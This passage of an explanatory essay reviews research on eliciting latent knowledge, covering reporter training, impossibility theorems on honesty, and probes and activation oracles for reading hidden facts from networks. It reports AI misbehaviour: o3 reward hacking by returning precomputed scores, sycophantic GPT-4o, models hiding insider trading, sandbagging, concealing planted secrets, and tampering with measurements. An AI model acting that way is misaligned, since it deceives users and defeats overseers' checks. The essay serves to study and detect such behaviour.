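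A more radical proposal, called imitative generalisation, skips the explanations. It searches for the change to people's own Bayes net that would most improve their predictions, and people then adopt the new net. This fails if the ontologies don't match. The best net might have no nodes for "diamond" or "robber", in which case people who adopted it could predict every pixel but couldn't label anything except pixels. Christiano and colleagues compare this to receiving the code of a simulation that contains us. We might eventually recognise ourselves in it, and the right correspondence might then seem obvious, but they want a procedure for recognising the correspondence in any Bayes net, and they don't have one.

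### What would an honest answer be?

An ontology mismatch also makes it unclear what the reporter should say. Suppose an AI's world model contains only constantly changing physical fields, and someone asks whether a chair is the same one they sat on a minute ago. Nothing in the model stays the same for a minute, but Christiano and colleagues think the AI should answer "yes", because "it's the same chair" is how the person explains why the chair looks the same, and that explanation is basically right. It would be wrong if somebody had swapped the chair for a copy, since the chair would then look the same because somebody had chosen a matching copy.

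Christiano and colleagues therefore suggest comparing explanations instead of objects. This works less well when the human concept is mistaken. Suppose people believe that miasma, or bad air, causes flu, while the AI attributes it to viruses. If ten people fall ill after a party, they want the AI to say that miasma was present, since something real causes the pattern that people call miasma. If a poisoner had chosen the same ten people from the guest list, the AI should say that there was no miasma. They admit that the boundaries are fuzzy and consider this more a philosophical problem than a machine learning one.

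*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* limits the problem to "narrow" elicitation, which covers questions that people already understand and that have a clear answer. Even for these questions, it has no formal definition of what an AI knows, so it relies on signs such as whether the AI predicts the visible effects of an event while denying that the event happened. It suggests that narrow answers may be enough for safety. If people can reliably find out whether they are safe and whether the cameras show what is really happening, they can leave harder questions about the future to wiser versions of themselves.

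### Penalising the wrong reporter

If the data can't separate the two reporters, developers could penalize some feature of the human simulator during training. Christiano and colleagues assume that the labels contain no errors. Both reporters then fit the data equally well, and training selects the one with the lower penalty.

An obvious choice is to penalise complexity, but this can favour the human simulator when the predictor is large. The human simulator has to contain a model of everything people use to interpret a video, while the direct translator needs only a rule for each concept. These rules get longer as the predictor's model becomes larger and stranger. Suppose the human simulator takes 10 million bits to describe, however large the predictor is, because it models people. A direct translator might take 1 million bits for a simple predictor and 100 million for a huge one.

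The builder could penalise computing time instead. The human simulator must interpret a whole video to answer one question, while the direct translator can reuse work the predictor has already done. However, if the predictor's net has 10¹³ nodes, even a quick look at the relevant ones could take longer than simulating a person. The penalty would work if the training questions required human reasoning that was extremely slow to simulate, but some hard questions wouldn't help, because both reporters might fail on something like an encrypted message. Christiano and colleagues could not rule out that a clever set of questions would give the direct translator a lasting advantage. They considered this approach more hopeful than the attempts to improve the data.

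The builder could also penalise a reporter for relying on "downstream" variables, which the predictor calculates late. The video depends on what happens in the room, so the predictor calculates the theft before it calculates the final frames. Suppose a robber hides the theft behind a fake screen that later rips. The direct translator can answer as soon as the predictor has calculated the theft, but the human simulator can't answer until the predictor has calculated whether the rip shows on camera.

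The breaker responds with a more careful robber, who first tampers with the camera so that nobody will notice a theft, and only then decides whether to steal the diamond. Once he has tampered with the camera, people are certain to believe the diamond stayed, even though he has not yet decided whether to take it. A reporter can save time by answering "safe" as soon as it can show either that the diamond will be there or that people will think so. This shortcut causes no errors in training, where people are always right, but it gives the wrong answer when the careful robber steals the diamond.

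Christiano and colleagues also consider penalising reporters that work with many different predictors. A direct translator might check whether node 38 equals node 187, so it would produce nonsense with any other predictor, whereas a human simulator needs only the video. But a human simulator could store a description of the intended predictor and produce nonsense when connected to any other. This would add little complexity if the predictor were simple to describe, such as a simulation of a vast number of atoms that all obey a few laws.

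Finally, people could compare answers across cases. If two break-ins are nearly identical but the tampering is visible in only one, a reporter that mentions tampering only in that case looks suspicious. A bad reporter could learn to appear consistent on every check people can apply, although this might take more work than answering honestly.

None of these counterexamples shows that ordinary training would produce a human simulator. Several need a predictor far larger than a person's model of the world, and the penalties may well help in less extreme cases. In 2021, Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at perhaps 50%.

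### What the impossibility theorems prove

Friedl and colleagues formalize the problem with causal influence diagrams, which are Bayes nets with added kinds of variable for an agent's decisions and its utility. Here, the utility is the reward in training. An arrow from a variable into a decision means that the agent knows that variable's value when it decides.

An agent that judges whether computer code is correct illustrates the impossibility theorems. Y is whether the code is correct, D is the agent's answer, and E is a human engineer's verdict. The reward U is 1 if D matches E and 0 otherwise. For simple code, the engineer can see whether it is correct, so there is an arrow from Y to E. For code with a subtle fault, Y is latent for the engineer, who has to guess. In both cases, the reward depends on Y only through the engineer's verdict.

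An answer is truthful if D = Y. Honesty depends on what the agent believes, so the definition uses the agent's own model of the world, M_A. An answer y is honest if

P(Y = y | what the agent observes, M_A) ≥ P(Y = y′ | what the agent observes, M_A)

for every other possible answer y′. A football referee who relies on linesmen with 99% accuracy, and repeats one of their rare mistakes, is honest but not truthful.

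This definition requires only the agent's best guess, which can be misleading. Suppose an agent gives a 30% probability to the diamond being in the vault and 17.5% to each of four other places. If we ask it where the diamond is, "in the vault" counts as an honest answer, even though the agent gives a 70% probability to the diamond being somewhere else. Asking whether the diamond is in the vault would get the more useful answer "no".

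Friedl and colleagues show that, in suitable environments, honesty and truthfulness coincide for an agent that is capable enough and whose observations determine the answer. Their next two theorems show why rewarding true answers may still not produce honesty, even though the earlier result suggests that approach.

Theorem 5.1 covers evaluators who make learnable mistakes in training. A mistake is learnable if the agent's best guess about the verdict should differ from its best guess about the truth. Suppose a certain kind of code is faulty 90% of the time, but the engineer approves it 80% of the time. The honest answer, "incorrect", earns an average reward of 0.2 and "correct" earns 0.8, so an agent that maximises its reward must answer "correct". According to the theorem, every robustly capable agent, one that chooses the best policy under every relevant condition, will be an evaluation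 simulator and therefore dishonest. Random slips don't have this effect. If the engineer reversed one verdict in ten at random, the agent's best guess about the truth would still be its best guess about the verdict.

Theorem 5.2 covers an evaluator who makes no mistakes in training but would make some under other conditions. In the example, all the training code is easy enough for the engineer to judge, and the subtle faults appear only later. Giving the answer most likely to be true and matching the engineer's answer therefore lead to the same best behaviour in training. An agent whose goal is to match the engineer gets a perfect training score, then later approves faulty code that the engineer would approve. According to the theorem, a training method that is indifferent between robustly capable agents may produce this agent instead of an honest one. This is a case of goal misgeneralisation,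 as with the CoinRun agents that ran past the coin.

The word "may" matters because the theorem gives no probability. A method is indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, it could produce either. Friedl and colleagues summarise the result as ruling out certain success for any feedback that depends only on behaviour, but the theorem also assumes indifference. Gradient descent might strongly tend to find honest agents, and if developers knew this, the theorem would not apply. It also doesn't apply to a penalty that reliably favours the direct translator, or to a method that inspects the agent's internals and rejects evaluation simulators. So the theorem doesn't refute the approaches that Christiano and colleagues tried, but it shows why something like them is necessary.

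Theorem 5.1 also requires that the agent's answer not affect anything else that affects its reward. This suits an agent that only labels code. In the SmartVault, the reporter's answers help decide which plan the AI carries out, so the theorem might not apply there as it stands.

Both theorems also assume that the agent and the real environment share the same variables, and that each question clearly refers to one of them. The agent therefore already has a variable for whatever people are asking about, so the theorems do not cover ontology mismatch. Friedl and colleagues acknowledge this and ask what it would mean for an agent to answer honestly about a variable that matches nothing in its world model. For the diamond machine, the results show that a shared concept of diamond would not guarantee honest answers about diamonds.

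### Would success prove too much?

An argument from 2022 begins with the assumption that the problem has been solved. The assumed solution is an automatic procedure that receives correct labels for an "easy set" of cases, the ones people can judge perfectly, and produces a reporter with two guarantees. The reporter never answers "yes" to "Is the diamond in the vault?" when the truth is "no", and it answers "yes" in at least one case outside the easy set.

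People can trust that new "yes", so they can add the case to the easy set and repeat the procedure, extending the set a little each round. If they can always find a predictor whose calculations contain the information needed for the next step, they should be able to continue until the set includes every possible case.

This seems too good to be true, because some cases depend on what people want a concept for. Organisers of a paragliding event had divided pilots into licensed and unlicensed when a very experienced pilot arrived from abroad without a local licence. They could have extended their categories in several sensible ways, and chose one that suited their purposes. To handle every such case correctly, a reporter would need to understand people's purposes, yet its training data contained only plain facts about easy cases. The argument's proponents suspected that no procedure could have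 both guarantees, but did not prove it.

Critics objected that a procedure can keep improving forever without covering every case. Suppose the task is to recognise Hungarian essays about astrology, and the easy set contains only short, simple ones. The procedure could learn to delete one blank space from the end of an essay and judge what is left. Each round would then add essays with one more blank space at the end, but never a difficult essay. This seems to refute the idea that small steps must eventually reach every case.

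They also pointed out that repetition can't create information that the original labels and sensor data didn't contain. In practice, nobody could be certain of each new "yes". If every round were 99% reliable and the errors were independent, 100 rounds in a row would all be correct only 37% of the time. Using several reporters and accepting only the answers they agree on would help, unless they had all learned the same mistake.

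A third reply was that a concept doesn't need to give an answer in every case. The reporter could say "ambiguous" if somebody had taken the diamond apart and put it back together atom by atom, and a planner could choose plans that clearly keep the diamond safe. The proponents answered that knowing which cases to call ambiguous also requires knowledge of people's values. Suppose a surgical robot turned a dog into its mirror image, down to the molecules. The dog would seem healthy but would starve because its body couldn't use ordinary food, whereas a mirrored diamond would be as good as before. An owner who had never heard of mirror-image molecules couldn't have warned the reporter about this difference.

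The third reply seems right about the vault, where many outcomes are clearly safe. The dog example shows that an unclear case can be hard to recognise, but the narrow approach of comparing explanations might help in that example. The owner could ask whether the dog looks healthy because it recovered from surgery in the usual way. The right answer is "no", so the owner could reject the plan without understanding why.

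### Do language models already know what "diamond" means?

A language model learns from text that people wrote. It can define diamond in English, tell it apart from cubic zirconia and explain how to test a stone. One might conclude that the model already has the concept and the word for it, so nothing is left to identify.

*Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (Barnett, 2023) makes a version of this case about human values. Researchers at MIRI had long said that it would be hard to specify a function that reports how good any outcome is. Yudkowsky had illustrated the difficulty with a wish to get one's mother out of a burning building, which a device could grant by throwing her out. Barnett argues that GPT-4 can already judge outcomes like this nearly as well as an average person. People can also ask for its judgements and read them, which makes it more useful than an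 AI that understands values but stays silent or lies. He does not claim that GPT-4 cares about these values.

In Barnett's summary, MIRI's side replied that the hard part was always supposed to be getting an AI to care, not getting it to understand. Barnett answers that they had described both as hard, and cites a 2017 talk in which Soares discussed specifying an objective and getting an AI to pursue it as separate problems. Rob Bensinger of MIRI acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky had not expected AI to become so good with language so early. That skill is a reason for optimism, because people can use a system that understands them to help train and check more powerful ones. Others warned that a function as good as human judgement might still fail when a much more capable system searches for outcomes that score well on it.

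Arbital's version of the diamond machine problem, which Barnett quotes, requires a function that takes a complete physical description of the universe, whereas GPT-4 takes a description in words. If that description mentions an empty pedestal behind a photograph of a diamond, it will output that the diamond is gone. If a newer model is given the camera's footage instead, a good enough photograph can lead it to the same mistake a person would make. A language model could therefore replace the human judge in the SmartVault without solving the original problem, because it would still need an accurate description of the room, which the reporter was supposed to provide.

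The objection is stronger if the language model is itself the predictor, since its words and its world model then come from the same training. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that language models may think mostly in human concepts, in which case a direct translator could be fairly simple. But a language model is trained first to predict what people write and then, usually, to produce answers that people rate highly. Neither goal is the same as reporting what it knows. A model trained only to predict text could write in fluent Danish that it doesn't speak Danish, if that were the most likely reply. Language models also have an unusually good model of what people would say, which makes a human simulator easy to build from parts they already have.

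Developers have seen milder versions of this. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The company said in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that one likely cause was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update changed how closely the model's answers followed the facts without removing its knowledge of them.

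Both sides have since restated their positions. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope argued in *AI Is Easy to Control* (2023) that human values are so common in the training data that AIs will learn them early, before becoming dangerous. Yudkowsky and Soares argued in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that training gives an AI goals its developers did not intend, and that understanding what the developers wanted will not make the AI pursue it.

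In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, described asking OpenAI's o3 to make a program run faster. Instead, o3 found the answer that the scoring software had already calculated and returned it. When METR asked whether this was what the user had intended, the model answered "no" ten times out of ten. It evidently had the concept of the user's intention, but that concept did not guide its work on the task.

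The same case is mildly encouraging for the approach of asking the AI questions, because o3 answered correctly. But METR could see what the model had done, so a human simulator would also have answered "no". Distinguishing the two reporters requires a question that the model knows the answer to but its evaluator would get wrong.

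## How well can hidden facts be read out of trained networks?

To tell a direct translator from a human simulator, researchers set up cases in which they know the answer but withhold it from the method they are testing. Most of these methods use the network's activations, the numbers it calculates at each layer as it processes a text, rather than relying on the network's own answers.

### How a probe works

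A language model represents each piece of text, at each layer, as a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. A probe is a small classifier that takes such a list and estimates the probability that, for example, the statement in the text is true. The usual kind is

p = σ(θ₁x₁ + … + θ_d x_d + b), with σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t))

where the x's are the activations, and θ and b are numbers that training adjusts. With only two activations, weights of 2 and −1, and b = 0, the activations (1.5, 0.5) give σ(2.5), or about 0.92, and (−0.5, 1) give σ(−2), or about 0.12.

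To train the probe, researchers feed the network statements labelled true or false, record the activations, and adjust θ and b, but not the network, until the estimates match the labels. The weights θ define a direction in activation space, so the probe can work even if no single activation represents truth. If a network represented the bench by the mixtures u and v, a probe could still recover the amount of diamond, s₁, because s₁ = (u + v)/√2.

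The labels have the same weakness as the button used to train the diamond machine, because they may match "people think it's true" as well as they match "true."

### Finding truth without labels

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to avoid this problem by using no labels at all. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. They gave a network each question twice, for example "Are cats mammals?" followed by "Yes" and then by "No". They subtracted the average activations of all the "Yes" versions from each "Yes" version, and did the same for "No", so that the probe couldn't simply detect the last word. They then trained the probe to minimise

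[p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]² + min{p(yes), p(no)}²

The left-hand term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe that always gave 0.5 would meet that condition, so the other term penalises such a probe. The total is 0.25 for probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5, 0.05 for 0.9 and 0.2, and zero for 1 and 0. The formula doesn't determine which end of the direction means "true", so Burns and colleagues used whichever gave the higher accuracy in their tests.

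They tested six language models on ten sets of questions, such as whether a film review was positive. The ground truth was the label that came with each question, and all the concepts were familiar. They left one model out of the averages because it had already trained on most of the question sets. For the other five, CCS was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers (corrected for favouring one option) and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels.

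Another result seemed more relevant to hidden knowledge. When Burns and colleagues began the prompt with a series of wrongly answered questions, one model's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS's accuracy rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%. But correctly answered questions had a similar effect, so the drop may have come just from the unusual prompt. The result therefore doesn't establish that the model still knew the answers and that CCS had found them. Burns and colleagues also had no models trained to deceive on which to test CCS.

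Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the formula doesn't single out knowledge. For any yes-or-no feature h of a question, such as whether it has an even number of letters, a probe that outputs h for the "Yes" version and 1 − h for the "No" version has a loss of exactly zero. The theorem doesn't show that training would find such a probe, or that a probe of the usual kind could represent it, so they also ran experiments.

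In one experiment, researchers added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt about a film review. CCS and two simpler methods that also use no labels had distinguished positive reviews from negative ones well before this change, but their accuracy fell to about 50%, no better than chance. The simpler methods sorted the reviews by the added word instead, and so did many of the CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting weights.

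Real text rarely contains anything so artificial, so Farquhar and colleagues next added an opinion, again chosen at random, from a character named Alice. The methods then predicted her opinion instead of whether the review was positive. In a subtler version, the prompt showed Alice giving wrong answers about companies because she disliked capitalism. Nearly half of the CCS probes gave her wrong answer for companies but did well on other topics. The simpler methods mostly stayed accurate.

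Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probes might not have represented Alice's beliefs at all. In the film reviews, the probes might have detected only whether the word "positive" or "negative" appeared twice. But the broader argument doesn't depend on what these probes detected. A person's beliefs are roughly consistent too, so adding more rules of logic to the formula wouldn't exclude a probe that tracks some person's beliefs. Representing the beliefs of many kinds of people, including its evaluators, would help a network predict text.

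This resembles the theorem by Locatello and colleagues that images alone can't guarantee disentangled latents, as Farquhar's team points out. A probe's result depends on which feature is most prominent. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) notes that subtracting the averages removes the most prominent difference between the two versions, but the next most prominent one may not be knowledge.

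A probe trained with labels worked well in all of Farquhar's experiments. Labels therefore help a great deal where people have them, though they record what people know rather than the information stored in the network.

### Models trained to give wrong answers

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023) tested whether labelled probes work when a network's answers are wrong. The researchers trained 96 models, from eight base models and 12 sets of questions, to answer differently depending on the name in the prompt. The training answers were correct when the name was "Alice" but contained a systematic mistake when it was "Bob". For example, Bob's answer to whether a city was in the northern hemisphere depended on whether it was east of Greenwich. In arithmetic, Bob accepted a sum only if its first digit was one too high.

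A probe trained only on Alice's prompts could learn to detect either the correct answer or the answer the model was about to give, because the two are the same for Alice. They differ for Bob. In the hardest test, the probe was trained on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested on the hardest quarter of Bob's. This imitates a situation where people can check only easy cases that they trust.

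They scored each probe by its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen true item above a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5. The best type of probe scored 0.79, compared with 0.53 for a probe trained on Bob's answers and 0.87 for one trained and tested on correct answers with Alice. The best probe therefore recovered about three quarters of the gap between those two scores. When the questions didn't also get harder, it recovered 89%.

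Probes on the middle layers tended to follow the correct answer, while those on later layers sometimes followed the model's output. Without an answer key for Bob, a researcher would need a rule for choosing the layer. Mallen and colleagues proposed using the earliest layer that was nearly as informative as the best one on the training questions.

CCS did worse. It recovered 54% of the difference when trained on Alice's easy questions and only 15% when trained on everything, including Bob's prompts. Its main advantage was supposed to be that it could use questions nobody can label. Varying the wording instead of using a single template also cut its recovery for one model from 67% to about zero, while the best labelled probe's recovery fell only from 87% to 83%.

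The researchers also tried to detect unreliable answers without identifying the correct ones. They recorded the outputs of probes at every layer on Alice's easy questions, then measured how unusual the probes' outputs were on new questions. This method distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of up to 0.95.

These results are encouraging, but the set-up made the probes' task easier. Training directly rewarded the models for giving correct answers in Alice's prompts, which created strong pressure to represent those answers. Training a vault's predictor might create no comparable pressure to represent whether the diamond is safe in a form that a simple probe can detect. The researchers could also look up or calculate the correct answers, which were about ordinary things like cities and sums.

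### When every measurement looks fine

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) turns the SmartVault into thousands of short computer programs. Each begins with a list, the vault, that contains an object called Diamond. A "protector" and a "robber" then run lines of code that can remove the diamond, add decoys, or rewrite the functions used to inspect the vault. Finally, the program measures the greatest shine and hardness in the vault and checks whether the vault's printed description contains the word "Diamond".

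| What the code does | Measurements | Diamond there? |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the vault | All three fine | Yes |
| The robber removes the diamond | All three show a problem | No |
| The robber removes the diamond but leaves an equally hard rock, and the protector has rewritten the other two measurements | All three fine | No |

The researchers trained a network to predict the measurements, so it had to represent tampering at least well enough to predict its effects. The task was then to rank real successes above fake ones without any labelled fakes. The training data included 5,000 simple programs with no tampering and 20,000 harder ones, 10% of which were unlabelled fakes. The measurements always match the truth in the simple programs, so a probe trained on those programs could learn to detect either the truth or the measurements.

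One of the more successful methods used failed attempts at tampering. If only some measurements look fine, somebody has probably tampered with them. The researchers trained a probe to distinguish these mixed cases from the simple programs, hoping it would learn to detect tampering in general, including when tampering made every measurement look fine. The method depends on some attempts failing, because an AI that always fooled every sensor would provide no mixed cases.

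Four methods beat the simplest ones on the vault programs. It is less clear how good they were, because Roger and colleagues write in one place that none came close to a probe trained on the true answers, and in another that all four did. The true answers were certain, because anyone can run a program and check the list. The concept was unusually precise, since a diamond was any object of the type Diamond.

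The methods did worse on more realistic data. One dataset contained stories about an AI that had to reach a profit target and sometimes faked the bank records instead. The method based on failed tampering did best but was far from perfect, and some simple probes ranked fakes above real successes. The ground truth was GPT-4's judgement of whether the fictional company really had the money, so a perfect score would only have shown agreement with GPT-4. No method clearly helped with code that passed its tests without being correct.

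### Unfamiliar data and sparse autoencoders

Later work tested probes on situations less like their training data. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained a probe on simple examples in which Llama 3.3 70B followed instructions to be honest or deceptive. They then tested it on scenarios in which the model hid insider trading or deliberately did badly on a safety test. The probe's AUROC was between 0.96 and 0.999. With its threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary conversations, the probe caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive responses.

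They still considered this too weak for a robust defence. The ground truth was whether a response was deceptive, which people could judge because they knew the scenario and could read the response. Deception also appears often in the text the model was trained on. A probe could score well partly by responding to deception as a topic, and such a probe would be less useful if an AI misled people in a way that didn't resemble any story about lying.

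*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that adding probes trained on sparse autoencoder features to a collection of ordinary methods brought no consistent improvement, although these probes sometimes did best on individual datasets. The paper tested them on 113 labelled datasets, including cases with few labels, wrong labels, or test data unlike the training data. The features could plausibly be a better starting point than raw activations because, if one feature already means "diamond", a probe should need only a few labels to find it, and mislabelled examples should do less harm.

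Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported a similar result in *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks* (2025). Plain probes detected harmful requests almost perfectly, even on unfamiliar prompts, while probes limited to a few autoencoder features generalised less well.

Both comparisons used concepts that people had already defined and labelled, which suits a plain probe. An autoencoder also produces features that nobody specified in advance, and these results don't settle how useful that is. But the features change with the random seed, which is a problem for anyone hoping to find new concepts this way.

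### Models trained to hide a secret

An investigator doesn't always know what question to ask. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), Bartosz Cywiński and colleagues built three kinds of model for this situation, each with a planted secret that served as the ground truth. Twenty models each gave hints about a secret word, such as "gold" or "moon", without ever writing it. Others behaved as if the user were of one gender but denied knowing which. The last kind followed an encoded instruction in its prompt without revealing it.

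Investigators tried tools that examine activations, including sparse autoencoders and the "logit lens", which converts a middle layer's activations into the words they make most likely. They also tried methods that use only the model's output. The best of these had the model write the user's next message, beginning with a phrase like "The secret is". A model trained not to reveal something in its own replies might still reveal it there.

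Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, used the same models to test a much more flexible kind of probe. An activation oracle is a language model that receives another model's activations along with a question in English, and answers in English. Its prompt contains placeholders. At each one, after the second layer, the researchers add an activation v from the model under investigation to the oracle's own activation h:

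h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v/‖v‖

The scaling gives the added activation the same length as h, so one oracle can handle activations from different layers.

The oracles' training set had about a million examples. Some were questions about a model's instructions, such as "What is the assistant's tone?" Others were yes-or-no questions about a text, and in others the oracle had to predict the words before or after the activations. None of the examples came from a model with a secret.

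The oracle identified the secret word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used activations. For the encoded instructions, the figures were 59% and 52%. The oracle matched or beat methods that used only the models' outputs on two of the three kinds of secret. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that these were clean tests, because the training had changed each model in only one or a few ways. Such narrow training can leave unusually obvious traces in the activations. To reduce this risk, ordinary conversation made up 90% of the training data for two of the three kinds of model.

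An oracle can also get the right answer without reading any hidden knowledge, by reconstructing the text from the activations and then answering as any reader of that text would. Researchers call this text inversion. An oracle that did this would be much closer to a human simulator than to a direct translator. To rule it out, Karvonen and colleagues taught models facts about 100 fictional people, then gave the oracle only the activations from a sentence like "My name is Maria Silva". A reader couldn't work out her favourite food from that sentence. The oracles named the right food, sport or other fact about 14% of the time for the open models and 35% for Claude Haiku 3.5. An untrained oracle was right about 5% of the time on the open models.

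The oracles therefore recovered some knowledge that was not in the text, but missed most of it. The open models gave the right answer more than 80% of the time when asked directly. But they did little better than chance on yes-or-no versions of the same questions, so they may not have stored the facts in a form that was easy to read.

Karvonen and colleagues warned that oracles often give wrong answers and aren't trained to express uncertainty. In March 2026, Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda reported that oracles were hard to use because their answers were vague and contained made-up details. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, accepted these criticisms but found that a reported failure to detect flattery was mostly a scoring problem. The oracle nearly always answered "No", which was correct half the time, but it tended to give "Yes" a higher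 probability when "Yes" was correct, with an AUROC of 0.83.

Bauer and colleagues also changed the training questions. A language model split another model's written reasoning into two parts and wrote a question about the second part that would be hard to answer from the text of the first. The oracle received only the activations from the first part. With this and several smaller changes, the average score on their new benchmark rose from 0.244 to 0.435, where 0 is chance. They describe the gain in ability as marginal, though the oracles became less vague and easier to use.

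Repeating a question helped identify more reliable answers. On the secret-word task, a single answer was right 46.6% of the time. When the researchers accepted an answer only if at least eight of ten attempts agreed, they kept 19.4% of the cases, and 94.3% of those answers were right. Repetition wouldn't help with a mistake that the oracle makes every time.

On some narrow tasks, oracles never beat a plain probe, even after further training, and investigators could often learn as much by reading the model's written reasoning. Oracles are more promising for open questions, such as why a model changed its approach halfway through a problem, but their scores are still low. On one such test, the original oracle averaged 2.1 out of 5 when given the last 50 activations, which was better than asking the model itself.

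### Concepts without a name

In all these experiments, the researchers looked for something they could already describe. A successful probe shows that people can reconstruct their own concept from the network's activations, but the network might represent the world with quite different concepts.

Michael, Botha and Tenney (2020), in *Asking without Telling*, found an early example of this difference. They trained a probe to detect whether a phrase named an entity, such as a person, place or date, but didn't tell it which kind. The probe could sort the phrases into as many as 32 classes of its own:

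P(entity) = σ(log Σ e^(W_i · x))

Here W_i holds the weights for class i. A high score in any class is enough for a "yes", so the labels don't determine how the phrases are divided among the classes. The researchers added terms to the training objective that favoured using many classes and assigning each phrase clearly to one.

They applied this to two older language models, ELMo and BERT. ELMo's activations produced a clear class for people, while BERT's grouped people with countries and nationalities. In both models, numbers up to about seven fell into a class with words like "first" and "second", separate from larger numbers.

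On a scale where 1 is a perfect match with the categories linguists use, BERT's classes scored 0.48 for named entities and 0.22 for grammatical relations. An ordinary probe, trained on the linguists' categories, scored 0.87 and 0.84 on the same network. Part of this gap may come from the method, because the classes also depended on the added training terms. Still, the gap shows that a labelled probe can make a network's ontology look more human than it is.

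People can easily understand a class of small numbers once they see it, but they might not recognise a class based on a property of transistors that no engineer has discovered. An activation oracle would have to describe that property in English and might give the nearest familiar concept instead. Bauer and colleagues expect better results from natural language autoencoders, which learn to explain activations without labelled examples, though these explanations are also in ordinary language. Friedl and colleagues call for more models with hidden knowledge to test methods like these, but researchers will already have words for any knowledge they put there themselves.

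### Answers nobody can check

Mallen and colleagues explain that they used questions with known answers because they could not have measured progress otherwise. Their "hard" questions were about less populous cities and larger numbers, which are hard for a small language model but not for a researcher with a database. Good results on these questions are some evidence about questions beyond human knowledge, but the evidence is weaker for questions less like those tested.

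A staged test can expose a probe that copies a poorly informed labeller's answers, but it cannot expose one that reports what the researchers themselves would conclude, because that probe's answers would always match their answer key.

Researchers could record a probe's answers to questions that nobody can yet settle, then score them once an experiment or a new instrument provides the result, as Galle's telescope did for Neptune. This would test probes on facts that no labeller knew during training. But it would work only for questions that people eventually learn to answer, and the results may come too late for a vault owner who needs to know now whether the diamond is still there.

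## What happens to a concept when a model of the world turns out to be wrong?

A new instrument can answer an old question or show that the question rested on a mistaken model. When astronomers saw Neptune through a telescope, they confirmed a latent variable that their model already contained. The discovery of the electron, however, forced physicists to give up the idea that atoms were indivisible. A goal can likewise depend on an idea that later turns out to be wrong, and the mistake can be in the AI's model or in the model of the person who set the goal.

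### A diamond machine that believes in indivisible atoms

Yudkowsky explores the AI's side of the problem with an imaginary agent called AIXI-atomic. Ordinary AIXI considers every program that could produce its observations, but AIXI-atomic considers only simulated universes made of indivisible atoms that follow the physics of about 1900. Because all its hypotheses share one format, its programmers can write a utility function that counts the carbon atoms bonded to exactly four other carbon atoms in any of them.

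Each simulated universe contains one computer, on which the agent runs, and a fixed rule converts the simulated light reaching the webcam into the webcam's signal. The agent therefore always knows where it is in the model. Classical physics makes some plainly false predictions, such as that a hot object gives off unlimited energy at short wavelengths, so Yudkowsky assumes the simulation includes patches for everything the programmers had observed when they built it.

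Now suppose the agent runs in our universe and sees the results of experiments in nuclear physics. None of its hypotheses includes a nucleus. The simplest one that fits describes a universe of indivisible atoms in which an enormous computer, made of these atoms, simulates nuclear and quantum physics and controls the webcam. This is the best explanation the agent can consider, although it seems absurd to us.

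The agent's utility function still works as written. It counts the diamonds in the universe of indivisible atoms, outside the simulation. In the agent's model, the stones on its owner's bench are only data in the giant computer, so they don't count. The agent will do whatever it expects to increase the amount of diamond outside, and Yudkowsky says it isn't obvious what that would be.

Adding the right hypotheses wouldn't help if the utility function stayed the same. Suppose the agent assigns 99.9% probability to a universe made of quarks and 0.1% to the giant computer. The quark universe contains no indivisible carbon atoms, so utility there is zero whatever the agent does. The agent can either make a tonne of diamond on Earth or do something strange that would add a gram of diamond outside the simulation, if there is one. The expected utilities are 0 and 0.001 grams, so it does the strange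 thing. As Yudkowsky points out, an agent that considers quark universes impossible behaves the same as one that doesn't care what happens in them.

A person who wanted diamonds and then learned about the nucleus would conclude that a carbon atom had always been a nucleus with six protons, surrounded by electrons, and that bonds were shared electrons. Yudkowsky calls this step utility rebinding, which means reattaching a goal to the right part of a world model after the model has changed. He wrote that nobody had proposed even a candidate formula for it. That is fair for realistic world models, but de Blanc had already published a procedure for very simple ones.

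### Rebinding without new physics

Yudkowsky expects that a machine may need to rebind its goal long before it discovers new physics, just because it finds a more efficient way to store what it already knows. One gram of diamond contains about 5 × 10²² carbon atoms. A machine that stored a token for each atom could save a lot of memory by replacing the list with a short entry like "diamond crystal, 1 gram". Its predictions would stay the same for most purposes, but a utility function that counted carbon tokens would return zero.

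A practical machine would probably keep several descriptions of the same thing, which Yudkowsky called a multi-level map. Its model of an aircraft would have wings when working on aerodynamics and atoms when working on chemistry. He knew of no theory of probability for such maps, even for an agent with unlimited computing power. He thought a theory with just two levels and a meaningful way to switch between them would be major progress.

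The goal must also account for how the levels are related. If both the crystal entry and the list of atoms counted as diamond, the machine would count the same stone twice. If only the crystal entry counted, the machine might let the inside of a stone turn to graphite, as long as the entry stayed the same. The levels don't always form a single hierarchy. One model might group people into families and another into companies, and neither kind of group is made of the other.

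Programmers could inspect the model and mark the diamonds again, but they would have to do this after every change. Yudkowsky's search for diamonds by their structure could rerun automatically, as long as each new model still described diamonds in a form the search could detect.

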